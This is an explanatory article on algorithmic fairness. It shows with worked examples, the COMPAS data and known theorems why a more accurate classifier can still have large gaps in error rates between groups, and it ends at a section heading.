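# Why higher predictive accuracy does not remove gaps in error rates between groups

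## What accuracy counts and how it can hide a failing group

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two kinds, such as scans with and without a tumour, or borrowers who will and will not repay. Most classifiers today are built with machine learning, in which a program learns the patterns that separate the two kinds from many past cases with recorded outcomes. Developers and buyers usually judge a classifier first by its accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right across all groups of people combined.

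A classifier with very high accuracy can still make mistakes about one group several times as often as about another. Algorithmic fairness, the field that studies such differences, has grown quickly since 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, though the program's maker disputed the report. Researchers had argued over similar questions in the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but never agreed on which notion of fairness to prefer. Some researchers now hope that better prediction will close the gaps by itself, but whether it can depends partly on what accuracy counts.

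### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers first give each case a score that rises with the likelihood that the case is positive, meaning that it has the property in question. The classifier then labels every case scoring above a threshold positive and every other case negative. Lowering the threshold catches more of the positive cases but also produces more false alarms.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 100,000 people for a disease. Group A has 95,000 people and group B has 5,000, and 10% of each group has the disease. The model misses 5% of the sick people in A and 40% of the sick people in B. It wrongly flags 0.2% of the healthy people in each group.

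| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Sick and flagged (true positives) | 9,025 | 300 | 9,325 |
| Sick and missed (false negatives) | 475 | 200 | 675 |
| Healthy and flagged (false positives) | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Healthy and not flagged (true negatives) | 85,329 | 4,491 | 89,820 |
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | 5% | 40% | 6.75% |
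| False-positive rate (FPR) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% |

The base rate is the share of a group that is truly positive. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing classifiers, defines two error rates for each group, with different denominators. The false-negative rate is the share of a group's true positives that the classifier calls negative, and one minus that is the true-positive rate, or sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of a group's true negatives that the classifier calls positive, which is easily confused with the share of flagged people who are healthy. In group B, the model flags 9 of 4,500 healthy people, a false-positive rate of 0.2%, but it flags only 309 people in total, so about 3% of its alarms in B are false.

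An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups' false negative rates (FNR) or false positive rates (FPR). In this example, the model classifies 99.1% of people correctly but has an FNR gap of 35 percentage points.

That figure averages over the groups, and B is only a twentieth of the population. It also averages over sick and healthy people, and nine in ten people are healthy and easy to classify. This second kind of averaging also happens within group B, where accuracy is 95.8% although the model misses two in five sick people. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model is least accurate for, can therefore look respectable even when that group's FNR is very high. A model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate in both groups.

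A group's accuracy can also look close to average when one of its error rates is higher than average and the other is lower. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Its accuracy for Black patients was only 3 points below average, but its FNR for them was 13 points lower than average and its FPR 5 points higher. The model therefore flagged both sick and healthy Black patients more often than average. Comparing accuracy alone would show the small shortfall but not the differences in error rates.

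Real gaps can be about as large as the invented one. Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement*, reports on a classifier with an accuracy of 75.5% and an overall FNR of 21%. Across age groups, the FNR ranged from 11% to 50% and the FPR from 25% to 46%. Across racial groups, the FNR ranged from 14% to 31%. The classifier was weak, and its figures don't show whether a stronger one would have had smaller gaps.

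### What it would mean for the groups to be treated alike

Researchers have defined equal treatment in several exact ways. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two conditions that concern error rates. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same FNR and the same FPR. Equal opportunity requires only the same FNR, on the reasoning that a positive decision is often the good outcome, such as a loan, and that people who deserve it should have the same chance of getting it. The model in the table has equal FPRs but unequal FNRs, so it fails both conditions.

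A model that performs well only on the majority violates equalized odds, and a perfect classifier always satisfies it. But a useless classifier can satisfy it too. If the hospital's model flagged nobody, its FNR would be 100% in both A and B, and the gap would be zero. A gap therefore means little without both groups' error rates.

Scores are calibrated by group if, in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive equals that score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, describe this as a guarantee that the scores mean what they are supposed to mean. With calibrated scores, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are sick in both A and B, so a doctor can interpret the score without knowing which group the patient is from.

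But calibration does not limit how many of a group's sick people fall below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and many of the sick people in B have scores near 0.3, along with a larger number of healthy people whom the model can't distinguish from them. These scores can be calibrated, and the model will still miss those sick people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ. In the table the base rates are equal, so the 35-point gap cannot come from that conflict.

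### How accuracy can rise while the gap widens

Now suppose the developers improve the model, but only for group A. The FNR in A falls from 5% to 2%, so the model misses 190 sick people there instead of 475. The FNR in B stays at 40%. Accuracy rises from 99.1% to 99.4%, and the FNR gap widens from 35 points to 38.

Nobody in B is worse off in this case, but accuracy would have risen even if some people had been. If the FNR in B had gone up from 40% to 60% at the same time, the model would have missed 100 more people in B and 285 fewer in A, and accuracy would still have risen to 99.3%.

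*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) expresses the overall error rate as the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size, so a small group has little effect on it. Lowering the FNR in B from 40% to 5% would spare 175 people a missed diagnosis but add less than 0.2 percentage points to accuracy. A developer who found it easier to lower the FNR in A by 1.8 points would get the same rise in accuracy and the same place on a leaderboard.

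Training can hide a failing group just as evaluation can, because models are usually trained to minimise their average loss, a measure of how wrong they are over all the training cases. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that this does not guarantee a low loss in every subpopulation. A low loss in every subpopulation is still possible, since both groups gain if whatever helps the model with A also helps it with B. The average loss does not show whether this has happened.

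### How badly a group can fare at a given accuracy

It is possible to work out exactly how much protection accuracy gives to a small group. The missed positives in B are some of the model's errors, so their number cannot exceed the number of all its errors. Dividing both by the number of positives in B gives a bound:

FNR in B ≤ overall error rate ÷ (B's share of the population × B's base rate), up to a maximum of 100%.

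In the example, B's share is 5% and its base rate is 10%, so its sick members make up 0.5% of the population. The first model's error rate is 0.855%. Dividing 0.855% by 0.5% gives 171%, and a bound above 100% offers no protection. The model makes 855 errors and B has only 500 sick people, so a model could miss all 500, make 355 other errors, and have the same accuracy.

Accuracy has to exceed 99.5% to rule out a model that misses everyone in B who has the disease. At 99.9%, the FNR in B can still be 20%. Accuracy alone guarantees an FNR of no more than 10% in B only if it is at least 99.95%, which means at most 50 errors in 100,000 predictions. The requirement is stricter for rarer diseases. If one person in a hundred had the disease, the same guarantee would need an accuracy of 99.995%.

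Accuracy limits the FNR much more tightly in the majority group, A. Sick people in A are 9.5% of the population, so at 99.1% accuracy their FNR cannot exceed 9%. Healthy people in B outnumber sick people in B, so the limit on their FPR is also tighter, at 19%. All of these limits are worst cases for a given accuracy, and a real model may do far better.

The bound is a special case of a more general result. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) studies the highest average loss a model can have in any subpopulation making up at least a given share of the whole. Its formula implies that, if losses are never negative, this worst-case average cannot exceed the overall average loss divided by that share. The bound above follows when each error counts as a loss of one, each correct decision counts as zero, and the subpopulation is the sick people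 in B.

Li and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable loss and look for the smallest subpopulation size at which the model is sure to stay within it. For the hospital's first model and a limit of 10%, the simple bound gives a size of 8.55% of the population. The sick people in A are a large enough group to be covered, but those in B are not.

Automatic subgroup discovery searches for clusters of similar cases on which a model does badly. It does not require anyone to name the groups in advance, which matters because the people a model fails may share no demographic label. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) applied this method to models for chest X-rays and skin lesions. Most of the chest X-ray clusters had an accuracy of around 90%, but some fell below 60%. One cluster found by the search, with 721 negative cases and 17 positive ones, had an accuracy of 5%.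 The chest X-ray clusters lined up with visual features of the images rather than with sex, age or ethnicity, and a breakdown by patients' recorded attributes had not exposed the failures.

Such searches require some caution. In the cardiomegaly work, accuracy across discovered clusters ranged from 61% to 92%, but the share of patients with the condition also varied, from 8% to 61%, which may explain part of the spread in accuracy. A search for clusters with low accuracy will also tend to find some where it is low by chance.

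### Stating a gap as a difference and as a ratio

There are two common ways to put a gap into a number. The first model misses 5% of the sick in A and 40% in B, which is a difference of 35 points or a ratio of 8. The two need not move together. Add a third model, which improves on the first for both groups and misses 1% in A and 20% in B:

| | FNR in A | FNR in B | Accuracy | Difference | Ratio of FNRs |
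|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5% | 40% | 99.1% | 35 points | 8 |
| Improved for A only | 2% | 40% | 99.4% | 38 points | 20 |
| Improved for both | 1% | 20% | 99.6% | 19 points | 20 |

Between the first model and the third, the difference has nearly halved while the ratio has more than doubled. Someone who wants to report progress can correctly quote the difference, and a critic can correctly quote the ratio. Sick people in B have gained more in absolute terms, since the third model diagnoses 20 more in every 100 of them than the first did, compared with 4 more in every 100 in A. But it has removed only half of the misses in B, compared with four fifths in A.

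Groups' error rates may be better compared by their ratio than by their difference. A one-point difference is trivial when the rates are 51% and 50%, but when they are 2% and 1%, one group has twice the error rate of the other. As models improve and error rates fall for every group, the differences shrink almost automatically, but the ratio still shows whether one group is being left behind.

Ratios of error rates can also mislead. If one group has an FNR of 0.001% and another 0.01%, the ratio is 10, but the difference is 9 missed cases per 100,000 sick people. Than's remedy is to set a floor, which someone has to choose. When the lower error rate is below the floor, the calculation divides by the floor instead, so tiny rates no longer produce enormous ratios.

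Another problem with ratios is that they depend on whether one counts failures or successes. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* makes this point about disease, where the size of a relative inequality depends on whether one compares the sick or the healthy. The same is true of misses and detections. The first model detects 95% of the sick in A and 60% in B, a ratio of 1.58, while the third detects 99% and 80%, a ratio of 1.24. The groups are therefore closer together under the third model if one takes the ratio of detection rates, but further apart if one takes the ratio of miss rates. For each model, the difference between the groups in percentage points is the same whether one counts misses or detections.

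Public health researchers faced the choice between relative and absolute measures well before machine learning researchers did. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, compared rich and poor in 43 countries and noted that the choice of measure can influence the conclusion and that there was no consensus on which was most meaningful. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, observed that studies do not often present both. *Measuring health inequalities in the context of sustainable development goals* recommends calculating both, and the same advice applies to classifiers. Reports should also give the two underlying rates, from which readers can calculate either measure, because one measure alone is not enough to recover the rates.

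### Sampling error in small groups

The rates so far have been exact because the example was invented. In practice, an auditor estimates them from a test set, and a small group supplies few cases. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) stress in *KAISEN* that an FNR estimate depends on even fewer cases, the positives in the smaller group, because only positives can be missed.

The usual 95% margin of error for a rate is about 1.96 times the square root of rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of cases. For an FNR of 40% measured on 500 positives, the margin is about 4 points either way. On 50 positives it is about 14 points, so the true FNR could plausibly be from 26% to 54%. A random test set of 10,000 people from the hospital's population would contain just 50 sick people from B. To get 500 of them, the hospital would have to test all 100,000 people or seek out members of B.

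Published audits do use numbers this small. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes an audit of a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. The audit compares true-positive rates between racial groups with 43 and 31 positive cases. At an FNR of 40%, the margin of error on 31 cases would be about 17 percentage points. The real margin is wider, because the 31 cases came from only 24 patients, and repeat visits by one person carry less information than visits by different people.

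Auditors often compare a measured gap with a fixed limit and declare a pass or a fail. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this practice brittle because it treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. *Same Model, Different People* supports this criticism. In 17 of its 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, the limit of 0.05 fell within the margin of error. Six of those 17 flipped when the same model ran under different numerical settings, and none of the other 43 did.

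Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group, and they show that no test can detect a disadvantage in a group below a certain size. Their main example uses the share of people who get an unfavourable decision. If 90% of the whole population gets one, even a group in which everyone gets one needs at least 35 members before a test can detect that it is at a disadvantage.

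Roy and colleagues measured the same limit for error rates on synthetic patient data, where they knew the true disparities because they had built them in. For each way of dividing the patients, they calculated the smallest gap they could reliably detect. For age, where the smallest group had 30 positives, that gap was 33 points. The measured gap by age averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases, but this does not mean that the model served all ages equally. For the hospital, their formula gives a smallest detectable gap of about 8 points with 500 positives in B and about 26 points with 50, so an audit that finds no gap in a small group may have had too few positives to detect one.

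Small groups can also make a gap look larger than it is. A common summary of the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates across groups, and chance pushes the highest up and the lowest down. If ten groups each have 50 positives and a true FNR of exactly 10%, the highest and lowest measured rates will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that commonly used summaries, including ratios, are biased upward in this way, and derived a correction for a measure based on the variance between groups. When they applied it to a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

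*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes reporting by group as standard. It also recommends combining two or three attributes, such as race and sex, where sample sizes allow, because overall figures fail to reveal problems in these combined groups. But each added attribute makes the groups smaller. In the income data that Lum and colleagues used, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contained a single person. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that analysts tend to drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category, so the audit also misses the people most at risk of being overlooked. The paper's partial solution is a statistical model that estimates performance in groups of fewer than 25 by using information from related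 groups. Where no such method is available, a sensible minimum is to report each group's rate with its own margin of error, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) suggests.

### The claim that better prediction closes the gap

Hardt and colleagues wrote that their criterion is "easier to achieve the more accurate the predictor" is, so that fairness is aligned with the usual aim of machine learning. A classifier that makes no errors has no error-rate gap, and the bound shows that one with almost no errors cannot have a large gap. At lower accuracy, the claim has to be tested empirically, and the evidence is mixed. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, found for example that among models for retinal photographs, those better at ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones tended to have larger gaps.

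In the hospital example, averaging explains how a gap of 35 points can coexist with an accuracy of 99.1%, but not why the model misses so many sick people in B. A better model will help them only if it removes the cause.

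## Unequal base rates: the gap that the best possible score leaves

In the hospital example, the disease was equally common in both groups. In practice, base rates often differ. For example, a disease may be more common in one group, or one group may repay a smaller share of its loans. An imperfect model can then have large gaps in error rates even if it predicts as well as its inputs allow. More training does not remove such a gap, though better inputs can shrink it.

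As Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s showed that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The dispute over COMPAS raised the same problem again.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and looked up which of them had a new arrest within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The counts they published give these figures:

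| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the two error rates. The FPR was nearly twice as high for black defendants and the FNR was much higher for white defendants, although accuracy differed by only 3 points between the groups.

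Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, defended it with a different measure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who truly are positive. A classifier has predictive parity when its PPV is the same in every group. COMPAS came close, with a PPV of 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups.

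Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica compared the labels given to people with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared how often people with the same label reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that large gaps remained at the higher cutoff preferred by some critics, who thought a score of 5 was too low to count as "higher risk".

Chouldechova also calculated the gap's effect under a simple sentencing rule that gives defendants labeled high-risk the longer of two sentences and everyone else the shorter one. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants is then the FPR gap multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With the figures in the table and a one-year difference between the sentences, black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half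 months more on average than their white counterparts.

### An identity that links the error rates to the base rate

Chouldechova showed that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict whenever base rates differ. The argument only requires counting people. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

- pN people truly are positive, and the classifier flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives.
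- (1 − p)N people truly are negative, and the classifier flags a share FPR of them, which makes (1 − p)N × FPR false positives.
- Among the people it flags, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive.

Dividing the number of false positives by the number of true positives must therefore give (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for the FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

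FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of being positive, which rise with the base rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different odds, their FPRs must differ in proportion to the odds, unless the classifier produces no false positives.

In the COMPAS data, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. The FPR was 1.91 times as high for black defendants. The identity gives this figure by multiplying the odds ratio of 1.63 by two other factors. The true-positive rate contributes 1.38, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended. The PPV contributes 0.85, because a higher-risk label was slightly more reliable for black defendants.

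If COMPAS had achieved its overall PPV of 61% and FNR of 37% in both groups, its FPR would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Northpointe could have closed that gap only by making the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changed the FPR and FNR, the measures that ProPublica relied on. But with the same error rates and a lower base rate, the identity implies a PPV of about 52% instead of 61%, so the mistake had inflated the measure that Northpointe relied on.

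Chouldechova calls the differences in error rates a direct consequence of applying a score with predictive parity to groups with different base rates. COMPAS may still have other faults, because the identity holds for every classifier, including a badly biased one. The base rates themselves may also be distorted, because they are based on arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily, its measured base rate rises, and the arithmetic is the same as if its members had committed more crimes.

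### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result about scores, with three conditions that a fair score might have to meet:

- The score is calibrated by group.
- People who truly are positive have the same average score in every group.
- People who truly are negative have the same average score in every group.

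The conditions on average scores extend the idea of equal error rates from decisions to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

Suppose that truly negative people have the same average score, x, in every group, and that truly positive people have the same average score, y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. This simplifies to x + y = 1 for a group with a base rate of 50%, and to 4x + y = 1 for a group with a base rate of 20%. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 3x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Every negative person then has a score of 0 and every positive person a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and other values of x and y are possible.

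This calculation requires less than full calibration. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Incompatibility* that each group's average score need only equal its base rate, even if individual scores are badly off. Smola and Smola relax calibration differently, requiring only that people with the same score have the same chance of being positive whichever group they belong to. This matters for COMPAS because its scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities. If base rates differ, only a perfect score can meet this condition and also give people with the same outcome the same distribution of scores in both groups.

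Neither exception to the theorem helps much in practice. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions but do not ensure it, as the hospital's 35-point gap shows. Perfect prediction requires that people with identical records always have the same outcome.

A model could still come close to perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must predict almost perfectly, unless the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The remaining question is how fast the gap shrinks as prediction becomes nearly perfect.

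### What happens to the gap as accuracy rises

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 10,000 people, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A test gives each person a score of 0.9 or 0.1 and flags those with 0.9. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so nine in ten people with the high score are positive, as are one in ten with the low score.

For the average score to equal the base rate, half of A must have the high score, but only an eighth of B. The test then produces these results:

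| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score and positive (true positives) | 4,500 | 1,125 |
| High score and negative (false positives) | 500 | 125 |
| Low score and positive (false negatives) | 500 | 875 |
| Low score and negative (true negatives) | 4,500 | 7,875 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 90% | 90% |
| FNR | 10% | 43.75% |
| FPR | 10% | 1.6% |

The test makes 1,000 errors in each group, and a high score indicates the same chance of being positive in both. But the test misses 44% of the positive people in B and only 10% of those in A. In both groups, a tenth of the people with low scores are positive. Most people in B have low scores, so the test misses more positive people there than in A, and B has only 2,000 positive people to A's 5,000. False alarms are more common in A, where negative people are more than six times as likely to get one as negative people in B.

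Now make the test more accurate by moving its two scores towards 1 and 0:

| Scores | Accuracy in both groups | FNR in A | FNR in B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 43.75% | 33.75 points | 4.4 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 4.0% | 3.0 points | 4.0 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4.0 |

As the test's errors shrink, the difference between the groups' FNRs shrinks roughly in proportion, but their ratio approaches 4. This is the ratio of the groups' odds, which are 1 in A and 0.25 in B. When the test is nearly perfect, almost all negative people have the low score and almost all positive people have the high one. There is one negative person per positive person in A and four in B, so the low scores include about four times as many missed cases per positive person in B as in A. The ratio of the FPRs also approaches 4, with A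 having the higher rate.

Higher accuracy therefore brings the difference between the two groups' error rates close to zero here, but it does not bring their ratio close to one. At 99.9% accuracy, the test misses three more cases per 1,000 positive people in B than in A. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many people take the test.

### Better learning and better inputs

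A model can become more accurate by making better use of existing measurements or by adding new ones, and the two affect the gap differently. Suppose 0.9 and 0.1 are the true probabilities of a positive outcome given everything the test measures, and therefore the best possible scores. One in ten people with the high score will turn out negative, and the data can't be used to identify them. A larger model or a million more training cases would not help. Getting to 0.99 and 0.01 requires a new measurement, such as a second blood marker.

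The squared loss makes this distinction exact. For each person, it is the square of the difference between the score and the outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative). The average squared loss of the best possible score is the irreducible error, which is 0.09 for the 90% test and 0.0099 for the 99% test. A model's excess risk is its average loss minus the irreducible error. More data and better training lower the excess risk, while better inputs lower the irreducible error.

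Lowering the excess risk can even create a gap where there was none. For example, a model that has learned only the overall base rate gives all 20,000 people a score of 0.35. It flags nobody, so its FNR is 100% and its FPR is 0% in both groups, and it is 65% accurate. If training then produces the best possible score for the same inputs, accuracy rises to 90% and both groups have far fewer missed cases, but the FNR gap grows from zero to 34 points.

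Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain this with an equation for scores that are calibrated in the population as a whole. They measure miscalibration by how much the groups' chances of being positive differ at the same score, and imbalance by how much the groups' average scores differ at the same true outcome. Each measure is a weighted sum, with more weight where both groups have many people. Together they always satisfy

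miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared loss × (A's share of all positive people − A's share of all negative people)

In the example, group A has 71% of the positive people and 38% of the negative people, a difference of 0.33. The model that gives everyone a score of 0.35 has a loss of 0.2275. Multiplying that loss by 0.33 gives a total of 0.075, all of it from miscalibration. The best possible score has a loss of 0.09, which gives a total of 0.030, all of it from imbalance.

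Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, since a more accurate score always has a smaller total. This is true of the total, which fell by more than half here, but the imbalance rose from zero to 0.030, so anyone concerned specifically with error rates could reasonably say that things got worse. Elzayn and Goldin also acknowledge that the total can look small when large violations in opposite directions cancel out.

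### How learning affects calibration and separation

In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) study how ordinary training without a fairness requirement affects fairness. They prove one bound for calibration and another for separation, the condition that scores do not depend on group among people with the same true outcome.

Liu and colleagues define the calibration gap as the average distance between a person's score and the actual share of positives among people in the same group with the same score. With squared loss, this gap is at most four times the square root of the excess risk, so a model with an excess risk of 0.0001 has a gap of at most 0.04. Good calibration by group is therefore a by-product of good learning. Liu and colleagues also show that the square-root dependence is unavoidable in the worst case.

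For a single group, the calibration gap is at most twice the square root of the excess risk divided by the group's share of the population. At the same excess risk, a group that makes up 5% of the population could have a gap of up to 0.09. The guarantee is therefore weaker for small groups, whose errors have little effect on overall accuracy.

Liu and colleagues measure excess risk against the best possible score that also uses group membership. If the outcome depends on group membership in a way that the model's inputs do not capture, some of this excess risk will remain however much data the model has.

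The separation gap is the average distance between a group's mean score and everyone's mean score, among people with the same true outcome. Here the limit is a floor:

separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2 × √(excess risk)

C measures noise, the share of the variation in outcomes that even the best possible score leaves unexplained. It is 0 when the inputs fully determine every outcome and 1 when they are useless for predicting them. Q measures how much base rates vary across groups, as the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall one.

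In the two-score example, with groups of equal size, the overall base rate is 35% and each group's base rate is 15 percentage points away from it, so Q is 0.15. The variance of the outcome is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Neither test has excess risk, so the floor on the separation gap is C × Q. For the 90% test, C is 0.09 ÷ 0.2275, or 0.40, and the floor is 0.059. For the 99% test, the floor is 0.0065. Calculating the separation gap of the 90% test directly also gives 0.059, so its gap equals the floor.

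As a model improves on the same inputs, its excess risk shrinks and the floor rises towards C × Q. Better inputs lower C and therefore C × Q. The developer cannot change Q by changing the model.

The floor guarantees a gap only for models that are already very close to the best possible score. In the 90% example, it is above zero only when the excess risk is below about 0.0009, or 1% of the irreducible error. In the 99% example, the limit is about 0.1% of the irreducible error. A less well-trained model may have a smaller or larger separation gap than the best possible score, and the theorem does not determine which.

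Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on the Adult dataset, which has 14 facts about each of 48,842 people and records whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regression, a standard prediction method, on increasing numbers of people and averaged the results over ten random trials. More training data lowered the loss on people the model had not seen. It also lowered the amount that a person's group still adds to the prediction once the score is known, a gap closely related to the calibration gap. For race, this gap fell towards zero. The separation gap did not fall as the training data grew.

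The experiment tests only one of the two ways to improve accuracy, since adding people lowers excess risk but doesn't change the inputs. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of inputs, and both the loss and the calibration-type gap rose when there were fewer. They didn't plot the separation gap for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether better inputs would have narrowed that gap. The experiment also used only one dataset and a simple model, and the irreducible error is unknown, so we can't tell how close the model came to the best possible score.

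Choosing inputs that do not reveal a person's group cannot fully work when base rates differ. Smola and Smola prove that, in this case, inputs that reveal nothing about the group, both in the whole population and among people with the same outcome, also reveal nothing about the outcome. One can instead remove just part of the group information, but the greater the difference in base rates, the more fairness one has to give up to keep the same predictive power. To shrink the gap without this trade-off, a new input has to provide more information about the outcome.

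### When a shared threshold must favour one group

The theorems about scores concern averages, so they don't settle whether error rates are equal at a particular threshold. A calibrated score can have equal error rates at a shared threshold even when base rates differ. Suppose scores are calibrated in two groups. In group A, half the people score 0.8 and half score 0.2, so the base rate is 50%. In group B, 32% score 0.5 and 68% score about 0.06, so the base rate is 20%. With a threshold of 0.4, the FNR and the FPR are both 20% in each group.

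This works only because the scores are distributed in an unusual way. From lowest to highest, they belong to B, A, B and A in turn. The classifier also lacks predictive parity, because a flagged person has an 80% chance of being positive in A but only a 50% chance in B.

*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) excludes such cases with two assumptions. First, a given score means the same chance of being positive in both groups, and this chance rises with the score. Second, as the score rises, people from one group become steadily more common relative to people from the other, a property called a monotone likelihood ratio.

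Under these assumptions the group with the higher base rate has a lower FNR and a higher FPR at every shared threshold, except thresholds so extreme that everyone falls on the same side. Moving the threshold can change the size of the gaps but not their direction. Camp also proves that at least one of the following must hold:

- The ratio of the FNRs is at least as large as the ratio of the groups' base rates.
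- The ratio of the FPRs is at least as large as the ratio of the shares of truly negative people.

With base rates of 50% in A and 20% in B, the FNR in B must be at least 2.5 times that in A, or the FPR in A must be at least 1.6 times that in B. These minimums are the same however accurate the model is, as long as it makes some errors of both kinds. In the two-score example, both ratios stay well above these minimums at every level of accuracy.

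An auditor can check both assumptions from a model's scores and the recorded outcomes, without knowing anyone's true risk. Camp found that both held approximately for COMPAS. The black share of defendants rose with the score, and a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest in both groups. The base rates imply a minimum ratio of 1.31 for the FNRs or 1.25 for the FPRs. The actual ratios were 1.70 and 1.91. Camp also cites Gaebler and Goel, who found the same pattern in data on loans, police searches and law school admissions.

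A shared threshold can favour either group, depending on what a positive decision leads to. If people who are flagged are detained, the harm comes from false alarms, which fall mostly on the group with the higher base rate. If people who are predicted to repay get loans, the harm comes from misses, and the group that repays less often has more of its good borrowers turned away.

Camp doubts that we can learn much about unfairness from such gaps, and supports this with an imaginary county adapted from earlier work by Corbett-Davies and Goel. The police there begin to arrest many more black residents for minor offences. These people have low scores and mostly do not reoffend, so they add true negatives. In the Broward data, adding about 1,640 black defendants with low scores and no new arrest would lower the black FPR to the white level. This would close the gap even though COMPAS would score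 everyone as before and the police would be treating black residents worse.

The example shows that an equal FPR is poor evidence of fair treatment when policing determines who is in the data, but not that a large gap is harmless to the people wrongly flagged. Camp also warns against using these results as an excuse not to check a model for harm to particular groups.

The results help identify cases that base rates cannot fully explain. Under Camp's assumptions, the group with the higher base rate always has the lower FNR. If an audit finds that a model misses a larger share of the positive people in that group than in the other, at least one of the assumptions must be false. The same score may mean different things in the two groups, or the model may separate positive from negative people less well in one of them.

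## Unequal information and unequal data: why some groups are harder to predict

A model may separate positive from negative cases less well in one group because its inputs are less informative about that group, or because its training data contained too few people from that group. Much of the research concerns lending, where banks have long records on some applicants and almost nothing on others. A positive case here is an applicant who would repay, so a false negative is an applicant who would repay but whom the lender turns away.

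### How uncertainty pulls scores towards the group average

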